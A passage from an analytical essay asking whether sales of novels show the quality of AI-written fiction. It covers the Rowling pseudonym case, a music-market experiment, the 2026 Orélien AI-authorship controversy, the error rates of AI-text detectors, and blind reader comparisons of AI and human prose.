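J. K. Rowling, who wrote the Harry Potter books, unintentionally tested this when she published *The Cuckoo's Calling* in April 2013 as Robert Galbraith, supposedly a retired military policeman. Some publishers had rejected the manuscript, according to Firstpost's *Rowling reveals she wrote 'The Cuckoo's Calling', sends sales soaring*. Reviewers liked the book, but few people bought it until a newspaper named the real author in July. Battersby (2013), in *JK Rowling's unmasking boosts sales of The Cuckoo's Calling*, reports that hardback sales of the unchanged text then went from 43 copies in one week to 17,662 in the next.

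American sales rose more slowly because stock was short. BookScan counted 376 copies sold in the week ending July 14, according to Publishers Weekly's *Stat Shot, ‘The Cuckoo’s Calling’* (2013), and 3,630 the following week. The American publisher ordered another 300,000 copies and then 80,000 more. BookScan's count later reached 167,934, according to The Bookseller's *Little, Brown denies Rowling novel plans*.

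Reports disagree about how many copies the book had sold before Rowling was revealed as its author. Firstpost gives 1,500 hardbacks, whereas Battersby cites a trade report of fewer than 500. Associated Press' *JK Rowling says 'The Cuckoo's Calling' had TV offers* (2013) reports that Rowling counted 8,500 English-language copies across print, audio and e-book, and said that two television companies had already made offers. That is respectable for an unknown writer, and it suggests that some people noticed the book's quality. But 8,500 copies in about eleven weeks, across several formats and countries, is far below the several thousand hardcovers that an American list requires in a single week.

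Judged by sales, Galbraith was an obscure novelist one week and a star the next. The jump exaggerates the effect of Rowling's name alone, because the revelation that she was Galbraith was also a news story. But her name had already sold books without such a revelation the year before, when *The Casual Vacancy* sold 124,603 copies in its first week. We can't tell from this case how well a bad novel would have sold under the same name.

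Broader evidence also points to causes outside the text. *Success in books* (Wang, Yucesoy and colleagues, 2019) used machine learning to predict a book's sales before publication and examined which information helped most. The publishing house was a strong factor in every genre. The author's previous sales were also highly important for thrillers and mysteries, while the author's public visibility was more central for literary fiction. Book clubs matter too. In January 2026 the actor Reese Witherspoon's monthly choice was second on Publishers Weekly's hardcover fiction list, and the bookshop chain Barnes & Noble's choice entered at number 14.

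None of this fully separates quality from promotion. Publishers and book clubs read manuscripts before choosing them, so some of the apparent effect of a big publisher comes from the qualities that made it want the book. A book by an AI could sell well because of a good publisher, a large advertising budget or curiosity about AI writing, so its sales could be weak evidence of the quality of its prose.

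### The same songs in eight markets

Nobody can rerun 2013 to see how *The Cuckoo's Calling* would have sold without the leak. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this problem by building a small market and running several copies of it at once.

They set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it and download it for free. The website randomly assigned a fifth of them to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

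The researchers ran the experiment twice with different people. Each run had about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first run the songs appeared in random order, but in the second, people in the worlds saw them ranked by downloads, like a chart.

A song's share of downloads in the independent group served as the measure of its quality. That is quality in a limited sense, meaning how much this audience liked a song when nobody knew what others had chosen. Two further measures described the worlds:

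- Inequality was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 when one song has nearly all of them.
- Unpredictability was the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and then over all the songs.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also less predictable. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another, even though the audiences were alike and chose from the same songs. Watts recalls in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *It's Complicated* that one song came first in one world and 40th in another. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second run, where the ranking made other people's choices harder to ignore.

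Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If books behave the same way, one bestseller is decent evidence that its author isn't among the worst, but poor evidence that the author is better than the many competent writers whose books sold a few hundred copies.

It is unclear how far the result applies to novels. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention. But their 48 songs probably differed less in quality than manuscripts do. The songs came from bands that paid to join a music site, and the researchers had excluded bands that were already popular. Luck would matter less in a field that included both masterpieces and gibberish. Visitors also had little at stake in their choices. The median visitor listened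 to one song and downloaded none, whereas someone about to spend 30 dollars and ten hours on a novel has more reason to read the first page.

### How much the text matters

There is also evidence, however, that a novel's text affects whether it becomes a bestseller. In *The Bestseller Code* (2016), Jodie Archer and Matthew Jockers trained a computer model to tell *New York Times* bestsellers from other novels using only the text, with no information about authors or publishers. They reported that it was right about 80% of the time, which would not be possible if the text made no difference.

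Even with 80% accuracy, most of the novels the model picks will not be bestsellers, because so few novels are. If 100 of 10,000 new novels reach the list, and the model is right 80% of the time about both bestsellers and other novels, it will pick 80 of the bestsellers and 1,980 of the other 9,900 novels. A novel it picks therefore has about a 4% chance of reaching the list. That is four times the average of 1%, so the text clearly carries some information about sales.

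Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, asked whether readers agree about which books are good. They analysed 566,121 ratings that 67,012 people gave to 49,674 books on Goodreads, a large website for readers. Differences between books accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in ratings, while differences between readers, some of whom rate more generously than others, accounted for 30%. The rest would include individual readers' reactions to particular books. Among 5,464 practised reviewers, books accounted for 7.7% and reviewers for 18%, so experience seems to bring some agreement.

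Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that a stranger's opinion of a book deserves no weight at all, and that literary quality lies almost entirely with the reader. That is reasonable advice for someone choosing a novel on the word of one stranger. It doesn't follow that the opinions of a thousand strangers are worthless, because individual tastes tend to cancel out in an average while whatever readers agree on remains. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average, meaning the correlation one should expect between the average ratings of two separate groups of readers:

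$$R = \frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}$$

Here n is the number of readers in each group and r is the share of variation that comes from the books. With r at 0.035, ten readers give a reliability of 0.27, a hundred give 0.78 and a thousand give 0.97. So large random groups can rank books quite consistently even when individuals agree only weakly. Real readers are not a random group, since they choose books they expect to like. The study covers professionally published books, and readers would presumably agree more if it included manuscripts that no publisher would accept.

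Each place on a bestseller list reflects thousands of purchases, but most people buy a book before they read it, so the list is an imperfect measure of what readers like. The first week's sales depend on what people expect of a book, and 26% of the novels that Yucesoy and colleagues studied were on the list for only one week. A long stay is better evidence, because later buyers can hear from people who have finished the book, but it can have other causes. *The Help* by Kathryn Stockett stayed on the list for 131 weeks, partly because of a successful film.

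### How many failures lie behind a hit

The number of attempts matters even more for machines than for people. A person may need years to write one novel, but a machine could produce a million failed ones.

If companies released a million machine-written novels, each with a one in 100,000 chance of reaching the *New York Times* list, about ten would get there. The chance that none would is only about one in 22,000. Newspapers would report on the ten and have no reason to mention the other 999,990. Yet if about 1% of ordinary published novels reach the list, each machine-written novel had perhaps a thousandth of an ordinary novel's chance.

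The table compares this weak system with a strong one, whose books each have a 1% chance of becoming a bestseller. It shows how likely each system is to have at least one bestseller after a given number of attempts. The last column divides the strong system's chance by the weak one's. News of a bestseller should multiply the odds that the system behind it is the strong one by this ratio.

| Books released | Weak system | Strong system | Ratio |
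|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% | 630 |
| 1,000 | 1% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

A bestseller at the first attempt is strong evidence, and a bestseller somewhere among a million attempts is none. But the *number* of bestsellers among a million attempts would settle the matter at once. The weak system would have about ten, while the strong one would have about 10,000, if the list had room for them. (It has room for about 300 a year, and in practice the books would also compete with one another.)

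The same problem arises before publication. If an editor has a system write a thousand novels and publishes the best one, the public sees only one attempt and one success. Part of the credit belongs to the editor for choosing it. It is doubtful that the book still counts as AI-written with little human selection.

A convincing record would have to list every book the system produced for sale, with each title registered before publication so that nobody could omit the failures. It would also include how many drafts people threw away and how much they edited the rest. The books should appear under unknown names, with ordinary publicity and no bulk buying. The same publishers should also release first novels by unknown human authors on the same terms. Without that comparison, a high success rate might only show that the publishers were good at selling books.

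Suppose that 1% of the human novels reach the list and that the system's true rate is 5%. A test of 200 books would probably be enough to show the difference. The system should have about ten bestsellers, while a system no better than the human authors would have about two. Six or more would be good evidence that the system is better, since a system with a 5% rate would get that many about 93% of the time and one with a 1% rate would do so less than 2% of the time. With only 20 books, the expected numbers would be one and 0.2, and luck could easily account for either result.

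Established authors set a much higher standard. The 854 novelists published 5,396 hardcovers in the period, and 46% of those reached the list. That rate is inflated, because Yucesoy and colleagues included only authors with at least one bestseller, and many of them had a famous name and loyal readers. Very few novelists could match a system that published anonymously and came anywhere near 46%. But few publishers would launch 200 anonymous novels to test a system this way, and it is much cheaper to ask readers to compare texts without telling them who wrote which.

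## Books known or suspected to be written with AI that sold well

In the autumn of 2026, sales of a first novel in French passed 90,000 copies while its author denied that an AI system had written it. Publishers also dropped two English-language novels over similar suspicions. All three authors deny writing their books with AI, so none of the three is an openly AI-written bestseller. The French case in particular shows how hard it would be to establish that a machine had written a bestseller, and how much of the success would be due to people even if it had.

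### Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir*

Thélyson Orélien is a 38-year-old Haitian-Canadian writer who has lived in Canada since 2010. His novel, whose title means "It was that or die", follows a history and geography teacher who has to leave Port-au-Prince and crosses the Americas to reach Canada. Les Éditions du Boréal published it in Quebec on March 9, 2026, and Grasset in France on August 19.

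*L'affaire Thélyson Orélien montre une chaîne du livre en crise* (Crouzet, 2026) recounts that the book had a good deal of help before it went on sale in France. Boréal's editors worked on the manuscript for about five months, according to the firm's co-director Renaud Roussel. Boréal also auctioned the foreign rights. Grasset won those for French-speaking Europe, and eighteen other publishers bought the book for their own countries and languages. Crouzet thinks critics could hardly call the novel flat once so many large publishers had paid for it. Reviewers in *Le Figaro*, *Télérama* and *Le Point* admired it, but at least one early reader wrote on the book site Babelio that the chapter endings were like bad LinkedIn posts written with ChatGPT.

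The novel was first on the Datalib list for September 4 to 10, according to Le Nouvelliste's *« C’était ça ou mourir » de Thélyson Orélien en tête des livres* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Sarah Knafo double la mise* that Edistat, which counts sales of all kinds of books in French bookshops, chain stores and supermarkets, ranked it eighth for September 7 to 13, with 10,766 copies sold.

On September 21 it won the Prix du Roman Fnac, whose jury consists of 400 booksellers and 400 readers who are members of the Fnac retail chain. A few hours later an anonymous X account called Balance ton Claude (roughly "Denounce your Claude", after Anthropic's chatbot) announced that it had run several passages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classed them as machine-written. *Le Monde* then tested more than half of the book with the same detector. According to ActuaLitté's *Plagiat, IA : l'affaire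 Thélyson Orélien, la grande déflagration*, Pangram attributed over 95% of the text to AI, with "high" confidence.

Clubic's *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* reports that Orélien denies that any sentence of the novel came from an AI, though he has acknowledged using some tools for research. Grasset called the accusations "deeply offensive" and declared full confidence in him, according to 1news.az's *Novel by writer accused of using AI tops sales*.

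Journalists found plagiarism in Orélien's older work. A text that Radio-Canada published in 2012 largely repeated the preface to *Le Matin des magiciens*, by Louis Pauwels and Jacques Bergier. A 2013 letter closely followed a column that a Philippine newspaper had published five days earlier. *Top-selling novelist denies AI use, admits plagiarism 'mistakes'* (Rivet, 2026) reports that Orélien has admitted "mistakes" over plagiarism but still denies using AI. ActuaLitté points out that copying other people's work years ago does not show that a machine wrote this novel. The plagiarism may have made some people less willing to believe his denial.

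The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, had included the novel on its first list of candidates. On September 23 its president, Philippe Claudel, was still urging caution. He said he had very much liked the book and had never suspected AI while reading it. Two days later the academy removed the novel from the list. In its statement, the academy cited the plagiarism and judged that the novel was in all likelihood "very largely the product" of AI (quoted in Bouhadjera, 2026, *Plagiat, IA : le prix Goncourt exclut le roman de Thélyson Orélien*).

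Boréal suspended the author's promotional tour on September 24 but kept selling the book. On October 14 Roussel still said he had nothing that would settle the accusations. The firm then had an outside expert examine every draft it could obtain. On October 21 it announced that some of the files contained traces of AI tags in their metadata, and that it would not reprint the novel or publish anything else by Orélien (Bouhadjera, 2026, *IA et Thélyson Orélien : après des semaines de démentis, tout bascule*). Boréal added that it did not know how much AI had contributed and would probably never know for certain (PressAfrik, *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*).

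By then Orélien had stopped compiling evidence of how he wrote the book, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools. He was still denying the accusation on October 24, according to Gary's *Suite aux cas d'IA dans la rentrée littéraire, Gallimard prend des mesures* (2026). In November, Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reported that the German publisher had cancelled its edition, due in spring 2027, because of undisclosed use of generative AI.

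### Whether the dispute sold copies

The scandal may have increased the novel's sales, which would make them even weaker evidence of its quality. The table gives Edistat's French figures from Martin's report on early September and from three later reports: *Malgré l’abordage de One Piece, Sarah Knafo règne sur les ventes* (2026), *Qui mieux que Freida McFadden pour supplanter Sarah Knafo* (2026) and *Rebecca Yarros met les bons sentiments en tête des ventes de livres* (2026). The total for September 20 and both figures for the week of September 28 come from subtracting one published number from another.

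| Week in 2026 | Rank among all books | Copies | Total since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–13 | 8 | 10,766 | – |
| September 14–20 | 5 | – | 43,163 |
| September 21–27 (accusation) | 4 | 15,001 | 58,164 |
| September 28–October 4 | 3 | 15,519 | 73,683 |
| October 5–11 | 8 | 10,030 | 83,713 |
| October 12–18 | 19 | 6,699 | 90,412 |

The dispute did not make the novel a bestseller. It had sold about 43,000 copies in France by the evening before the accusation, and only four books of any kind had outsold it that week.

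The dispute may have added to later sales. In a second count, NielsenIQ recorded 12,506 copies sold in the week before the accusation and 18,254 in the week that began with it, a 46% increase, while Edistat recorded an 8% fall in the whole market. But the Fnac prize came on the same day as the accusation, and either could have brought in buyers. An unnamed publishing manager quoted in Noovo Info's *Les ventes du roman de Thélyson Orélien en hausse après la polémique* (2026) said sales had been rising every week anyway, so the effect of the affair was hard to judge.

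There is some doubt about that last claim. NielsenIQ's figure for the week of the accusation is about 22% higher than Edistat's. If the gap was the same a week earlier, Edistat's missing figure would be about 10,300, slightly below the 10,766 of the week before that. The novel would then have climbed from eighth to fifth because other books' sales were falling faster, and it would seem more likely that the prize, the dispute or both caused the jump after September 21. Even so, the jump was 5,748 copies, about 9% of the roughly 65,000 that NielsenIQ had counted by then. By comparison, when a newspaper revealed that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, its weekly hardback sales rose about 400-fold.

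Sales of Orélien's novel fell by 57% between its best week and the middle of October. Part of this is the usual decline of a book that has been out for two months. Over the same two weeks, sales of the politician Sarah Knafo's essay *Le casse du siècle*, which had led the list for most of September, fell by 43%. The lost prize and the abandoned tour may have contributed to the novel's steeper fall, but two books are too few to show it.

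The 43,000 early copies are the most informative evidence. Their buyers had no public reason to suspect that AI wrote the book, so neither curiosity about AI nor hostility to it affected their choice. If AI did write most of the text, its prose competed successfully with human writing in a large market where nearly everyone thought a person had written it. If Orélien's account is true, the sales are not evidence about AI.

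### Two novels that publishers withdrew

The Week's *When bots write books* describes two other cases in which the book did not reach American shops. Hachette cancelled the American release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* because it suspected that AI had generated most of it. The book was already out in Britain, where readers had listed features they associated with language models. "Sharp" or "sharply" occurs 159 times in 247 pages, adjectives and ideas often come in groups of three, and many sentences have the form "something x, something y". Ballard says that she did not use AI but that an acquaintance who edited the book did.

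Her answer leaves open how much of the text a chatbot wrote, since an editor could use one to correct some commas or to rewrite every paragraph. The stylistic evidence is also weak without a comparison. To judge a word that turns up twice every three pages, one would need to know how often horror writers repeated their favourite words before 2022, and human writers were fond of groups of three long before then.

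Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* was never published. Fourteen publishers bid for the American rights, and Falade, a Nigerian-born graduate student at Southern Methodist University, signed with a Macmillan imprint for more than $2 million. The deal collapsed after his agents told the publisher they could no longer support the book because of concerns about AI. Falade says he used AI only for research, and he argues that the cancellation was racially motivated.

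An auction is in one way better evidence of quality than a bestseller list, because the bidders have usually read the manuscript. Editors at fourteen houses evidently thought this one would sell. But a bid is a forecast of sales, which also depends on the author's story and on what is in fashion. The fourteen bids are also not independent opinions, because news of other bids can increase interest in a manuscript, much as visible download counts increased interest in songs in the experiment by Salganik and colleagues.

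In all three cases, professionals admired the text before they doubted its origin. A publishing executive told the *Financial Times* that "everyone liked" *Shy Girl*, and Claudel had liked Orélien's novel. Either AI wrote these books and experienced readers could not tell, or publishers and a prize jury have turned against human work. The first possibility would count in the systems' favour, but would show only that they can match the novels publishers already bring out every year.

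The penalties also limit what one can infer from the authorship that publishers declare. Publishers generally require authors to affirm that their work is original, and increasingly take this to exclude generated text, partly because AI-generated work has no copyright protection. An author who admitted to using generated text could lose the contract, prizes and foreign editions. Coral Hart, who told *The Guardian* that she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors not to disclose their use of it, according to Entangled Text. An openly AI-written bestseller from a large publisher could therefore be slow to appear even if AI systems were able to write one, and an undisclosed one could already have been on a bestseller list unnoticed.

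### What an AI-text detector can establish

A detector such as Pangram looks for features typical of language models in finished text. It has no access to the drafts, prompts or file history, as Clubic explains. Its reliability depends on how often it flags human writing (false positives) and how often it misses machine writing (false negatives). The company that sells Pangram claims one false positive in 10,000, and the company that sells GPTZero, another popular detector, claims 99% accuracy.

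The difference between these rates matters to publishers. From January 2027 the Madrigall group, which owns Gallimard and Flammarion, will run manuscripts submitted to its houses through a detector. Gary reports that the group has not said which detector it will use or what will happen after a positive result. Suppose a publisher screens 10,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 1,000, and the detector catches 90% of those. The table shows how many authors the publisher would wrongly accuse.

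| False positive rate | AI-written manuscripts flagged | Human manuscripts flagged | Chance that a flagged manuscript is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | about 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 900 | 50% |

A positive result would be close to conclusive if Pangram's false positive rate were as low as the company claims. If the rate were one in a hundred, a positive result would still be good evidence, but 90 honest writers would be under suspicion.

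Some authors report results that fit badly with the makers' claims. Antonio Bricio, an engineering consultant who writes science fiction, put his manuscript through Originality.ai, which was 100% certain that he had used AI. After he deleted a few sentences, the verdict changed to 100% human. If so small an edit can reverse the verdict, the tool's original certainty was unjustified. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz got a score of 82% AI for her own writing. These anecdotes don't show how common such errors are, because they concern particular tools, and people whom a detector classifies correctly have no reason to complain to a journalist.

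A 2023 study in the journal *Patterns* found that some detectors wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. ActuaLitté notes that the study tested other tools on English texts, so its results do not directly apply to Pangram or to a novel in French.

*Le Monde* also put the opening pages of about fifteen other novels through Pangram, along with five older books with a distinctive style, and the detector classed all of them as human. That is reassuring, but a fairly poor detector could produce the same result. One that wrongly flagged 10% of human novels would still get twenty in a row right about 12% of the time. Supporting a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would require testing about 30,000 human books with no false alarms. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because *Le Monde* tested more than half of Orélien's novel but only the first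 pages of the others.

Accusations like the one of September 21 are also less reliable if the accuser tested many books, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Balance ton Claude later said that it had found two more authors who had used AI, so it was evidently testing more than one book. If someone tests 300 human-written novels with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%. With the rate Pangram claims, it is 3%.

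Repeating a test with the same tool also adds little, because agreement between tests is stronger evidence when they could go wrong in different ways. The Goncourt academy described the analyses by researchers and journalists as convergent. But if something in Orélien's style caused Pangram to make an error, it would probably do so again when a newspaper submitted more pages.

Scores can also change with the version of the detector and the passages tested. ActuaLitté ran the novel through Pangram 4.0 and got 84%, with the label "Mixed", whereas *Le Monde* had got more than 95%. The same version gave 21% for another novel from the Goncourt's first list. Gary stresses that such a percentage is an estimate, not proof of where a text came from, and the 21% score is no reason to suspect the second novel's author.

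Boréal's discovery is therefore more important than another high score would have been. The traces were in the working files, not in the style of the finished text, so they could not have come from whatever might have misled Pangram. They are still a long way from showing that a machine wrote the novel. Boréal has not said what the tags were, which software left them or who carried out the analysis. As Clubic observes, such a trace could come from correcting, rephrasing or research as well as from generating whole passages. Pangram's estimate of how much of the text is machine-written may be wrong, and the metadata, though harder to dismiss, don't show the amount. Together they make some use of AI in the writing process likely but leave its extent unsettled.

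### Half of the new books on Amazon

AI-generated text is now common in books. According to The Week, a study for the US National Bureau of Economic Research found some in roughly half of the 2025 titles on sale at Amazon, compared with 23% of 2023 titles. The number of books released in the United States rose by a third in 2025 to more than 4 million, of which 3.5 million were self-published.

Detector errors affect a count like this differently from an accusation against one author. If p is the true share of books with AI text, s is the share of those books that the detector catches and f is its false positive rate, the measured share q is

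$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f \qquad\text{so that}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

A rather bad detector might catch 90% of such books and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If it measured a share of 50%, the true share would also be 50%, because the two kinds of error would cancel out. If it measured 23%, the true share would be about 16%. With errors of that size, the figure for 2025 would still be correct, and the growth since 2023 would be larger than measured.

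The rule for counting a book can matter more than the detector. Suppose a study divides each book into 100 passages, tests them separately and counts the book if any passage tests positive. With a false positive rate of 1% per passage, 63% of entirely human books would count as containing AI text. If most passages had to test positive, almost none would. Two careful studies of the same shop could therefore report very different shares of books containing AI text. Their results could also differ if one sampled every new title and the other only titles that sell, or only one genre. AI text is most common in popular genres such as romance, according to The Week, and in non-fiction about events in the news.

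"Contains AI-generated text" is also a much weaker description than "AI-written". It covers both a memoir with one generated chapter summary and the error-filled biography of the technology journalist Kashmir Hill that she found on Amazon. The biography's "author" had published nine other books that same week.

A share of titles also differs from a share of sales, because a survey of titles counts all ten of those books even if hardly anybody bought them. The Week states that human authors still dominate the book charts but gives no count. If that is right, either books with AI text sell much worse on average than other books, or some of the AI text on the charts has gone unnoticed.

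Cheap machine-written books can hurt a successful author even if none of them becomes a bestseller. Jess Michaels has published 117 historical romances since 1999, and ten of them reached the *USA Today* list. She says her sales have fallen so far as AI-assisted imitations multiplied that she is thinking of giving up publishing. She may be right about the cause, but a growing number of human competitors could have had a similar effect. Either way, she is describing the effect of many competing books, which isn't evidence that any one of the imitations is as good as hers.

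### How much credit a system could claim

Even if a detector could measure perfectly how much of a book an AI wrote, it would still be unclear how much of the book's success to credit to the AI.

AI can contribute to a book without writing any of it. Steven Rosenbaum used AI tools to research and organise *The Future of Truth*, a non-fiction book about how AI reshapes reality. In May 2026 *The New York Times* revealed that the book contained many quotations that AI had made up or attributed to the wrong people. Boréal now plans to have its authors declare any use of AI. According to PressAfrik, Roussel would accept AI as a research tool but wants style, structure and language to remain the writer's own. That is a workable rule for a contract, but research and structure are hard to separate when a chatbot suggests which events to include.

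The text is also only part of what people buy. Even if a system had generated 95% of the sentences in Orélien's novel, which he denies, he would still have brought it to a publisher, whose editors then spent five months on it. Boréal organised the auction, Grasset launched the French edition, and booksellers recommended it. The author's life mattered too. According to Crouzet, the press presented the novel from the start as an answer to the dehumanisation of migrants, and one magazine dwelt on Orélien's own journey and the autobiographical side of the story. A language model has no such journey, so the same text with a machine's name on the cover would have lost one of the main reasons people had for reading it.

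It is often impossible to say what percentage of a book's success is due to the AI system. Suppose an AI draft would sell 1,000 copies unedited and sells 50,000 after good editing. The book would lose 49,000 sales without the editor and all 50,000 without the draft. These losses add up to 99,000, almost twice the number of copies sold, so they cannot be shares of the total.

A comparison with a substitute works better. If an ordinary first novel had received the same editing, launch and author's name, how many copies would it have sold? If the answer is 45,000, the system's draft added 5,000 copies to what a typical human draft would have achieved. If the answer is 2,000, it added 48,000, and the system deserves to be called an exceptional writer of that kind of book. To make this estimate for a real book, one would need to know:

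- who supplied the premise, the plot and the characters, and how detailed the prompts were;
- whether the prompts included a person's own draft, or pages from existing books;
- which model produced the text, and whether anyone had trained it further on a particular author's work;
- how many versions of each chapter the system produced, and who chose between them;
- how much of the generated text survived, sentence by sentence, after the author and the publisher had edited it;
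- what the publisher spent on promotion, and how its other first novels sold with similar support;
- who the buyers thought had written the book.

The public knows something about how *C'était ça ou mourir* was promoted and how long the editing took, and knows that early buyers thought a person had written it. Outsiders have no reliable answers to the other questions about the book, and Boréal, which has collected all the drafts it could find, cannot say how far AI was involved. An author could settle most of these questions by saving every prompt, output and draft from the first day. At present, however, authors whose records would reveal the most also have the strongest reasons not to publish them.

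## Blind comparisons of fiction by AI and by human writers

A blind comparison asks people to judge texts without telling them who wrote which, so a famous name or a scandal cannot affect the result. In most such experiments since 2025, general readers (people without training in creative writing) liked short AI-generated fiction at least as much as short human fiction. In one experiment, trained writers also preferred the AI-generated fiction after researchers trained a model on a single author's books. Nobody appears to have published a blind comparison of whole novels.

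### Trained writers against three AI models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares excerpts by 28 trained writers with excerpts by three AI models. Nearly all the writers were taking or had completed a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing at a leading American university, and several have since signed contracts with major publishers. They earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit.

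The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of a particular author. The 50 authors included Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage, and they had to write their own version of that passage. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts.

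For the prompting condition, the researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same material as the writers, and each model wrote 50 excerpts. For the fine-tuning condition, they bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They then further trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose, leaving out the passages that the test would use. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which was compared with the three human excerpts for the same author.

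The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They saw one human and one AI excerpt and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt, with the odds ratio in brackets.

| AI method | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
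|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Which is better written? | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompting | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Fine-tuning | Which is better written? | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuning | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. A ratio above 1 favours the AI text, but 5.42 does not mean that readers chose it 5.42 times as often. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt, the ratio is

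$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

so 5.42 corresponds to about 70%. The shares for fine-tuning in the table are the paper's own estimates, and those for prompting follow from the formula.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the same experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases under prompting, whereas the table implies 73%. The higher figure matches 124 of the 150 pairs, so the paper presumably counts each pair once, by the majority of the three experts who judged it.

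Trained writers therefore preferred the human writing to the prompted models' by a wide margin, while general readers narrowly preferred the prompted models'. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned models' writing to the human writing. The fine-tuned text contained fewer clichés and other habits typical of AI writing, and was much harder to detect. Pangram, the detector in the Orélien affair, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Unless detectors have improved a great deal since, a publisher that screens manuscripts this way would miss most fine-tuned text.

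Readers made 4,320 choices about fine-tuned writing, but all of them concerned the same 30 AI excerpts, one per author. On writing quality, readers chose the AI excerpt more often than the human one for 28 of the 30 authors. This is good evidence about fine-tuned models in general, but weak evidence about any single author's model, because its next excerpt might have been much worse.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared costs. Their writers would have charged about $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript. Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating that many words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, which is 99.7% less. These figures exclude the cost of steering the model and editing its output. If that work cost $10,000 and the human manuscript needed no editing, the saving would be about 60%.

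The low price matters mainly because it allows many attempts. After fine-tuning, each 100,000 words cost about $3, so a publisher could generate a thousand drafts of that length for about $3,000, though paying people to read them would cost more.

### Imitation and invention

The experiment tested how well people and models could write a scene when given its events and characters, so neither had to invent a story. Both also had to imitate another author's voice. An MFA student who has spent years developing her own style may not write at her best when imitating Annie Ernaux, particularly from 20 short samples, whereas the fine-tuned model had learned from all of Ernaux's books.

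The method that worked best trains a model on an author's earlier books, so it cannot directly produce a new voice. Someone could blend several authors or train a model on an unpublished writer's notebooks, but the experiment did not include either approach. A bestseller may not need a new voice. Readers of a long thriller series mostly want another book like the last one, and publishers have often hired people to continue a series after its author died.

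Imitation can also become copying. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no sentences in the fine-tuned excerpts that were lifted from the training books, and little overlap with the original passages. A longer text would offer more opportunities for copying, though. IISc's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, an account of a talk about the experiment, mentions related work in which a model could reproduce 70% of a novel. A system that wrote a bestseller by repeating large parts of an existing one would mainly demonstrate memorization.

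The human writers were talented but not the best novelists alive. The real authors' passages served only as a guide to style and were not compared with the AI excerpts. A 58% share of expert votes therefore places the fine-tuned model slightly above good young writers imitating Atwood, but does not show how it compares with Atwood herself.

One informal test did use bestselling novelists. The fantasy writer Mark Lawrence (2025) published eight stories on his blog and asked visitors to rate them and guess which were by AI. He wrote one of the human stories, and Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron wrote the others. Together the four have sold about 15 million books. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, the stories were about 350 words long, and readers preferred the AI ones and could not reliably tell them from the human ones.

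That is a striking result against such opponents, but these four authors are known for long novels, and a 350-word story uses few of their skills. Lawrence thinks human authors would have clearly won with 20,000-word novellas. He could not test this, because busy authors would not write novellas for an experiment and few people would read eight of them.

### Whole short stories

Earlier systems did less well. Appel, Malecki and colleagues compared stories by an early version of ChatGPT with stories by 100 students. Their 380 readers found both kinds equally entertaining but felt less absorbed in the AI stories. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (University of Florida, 2024) described ChatGPT's stories as nearly as good as those by human authors.

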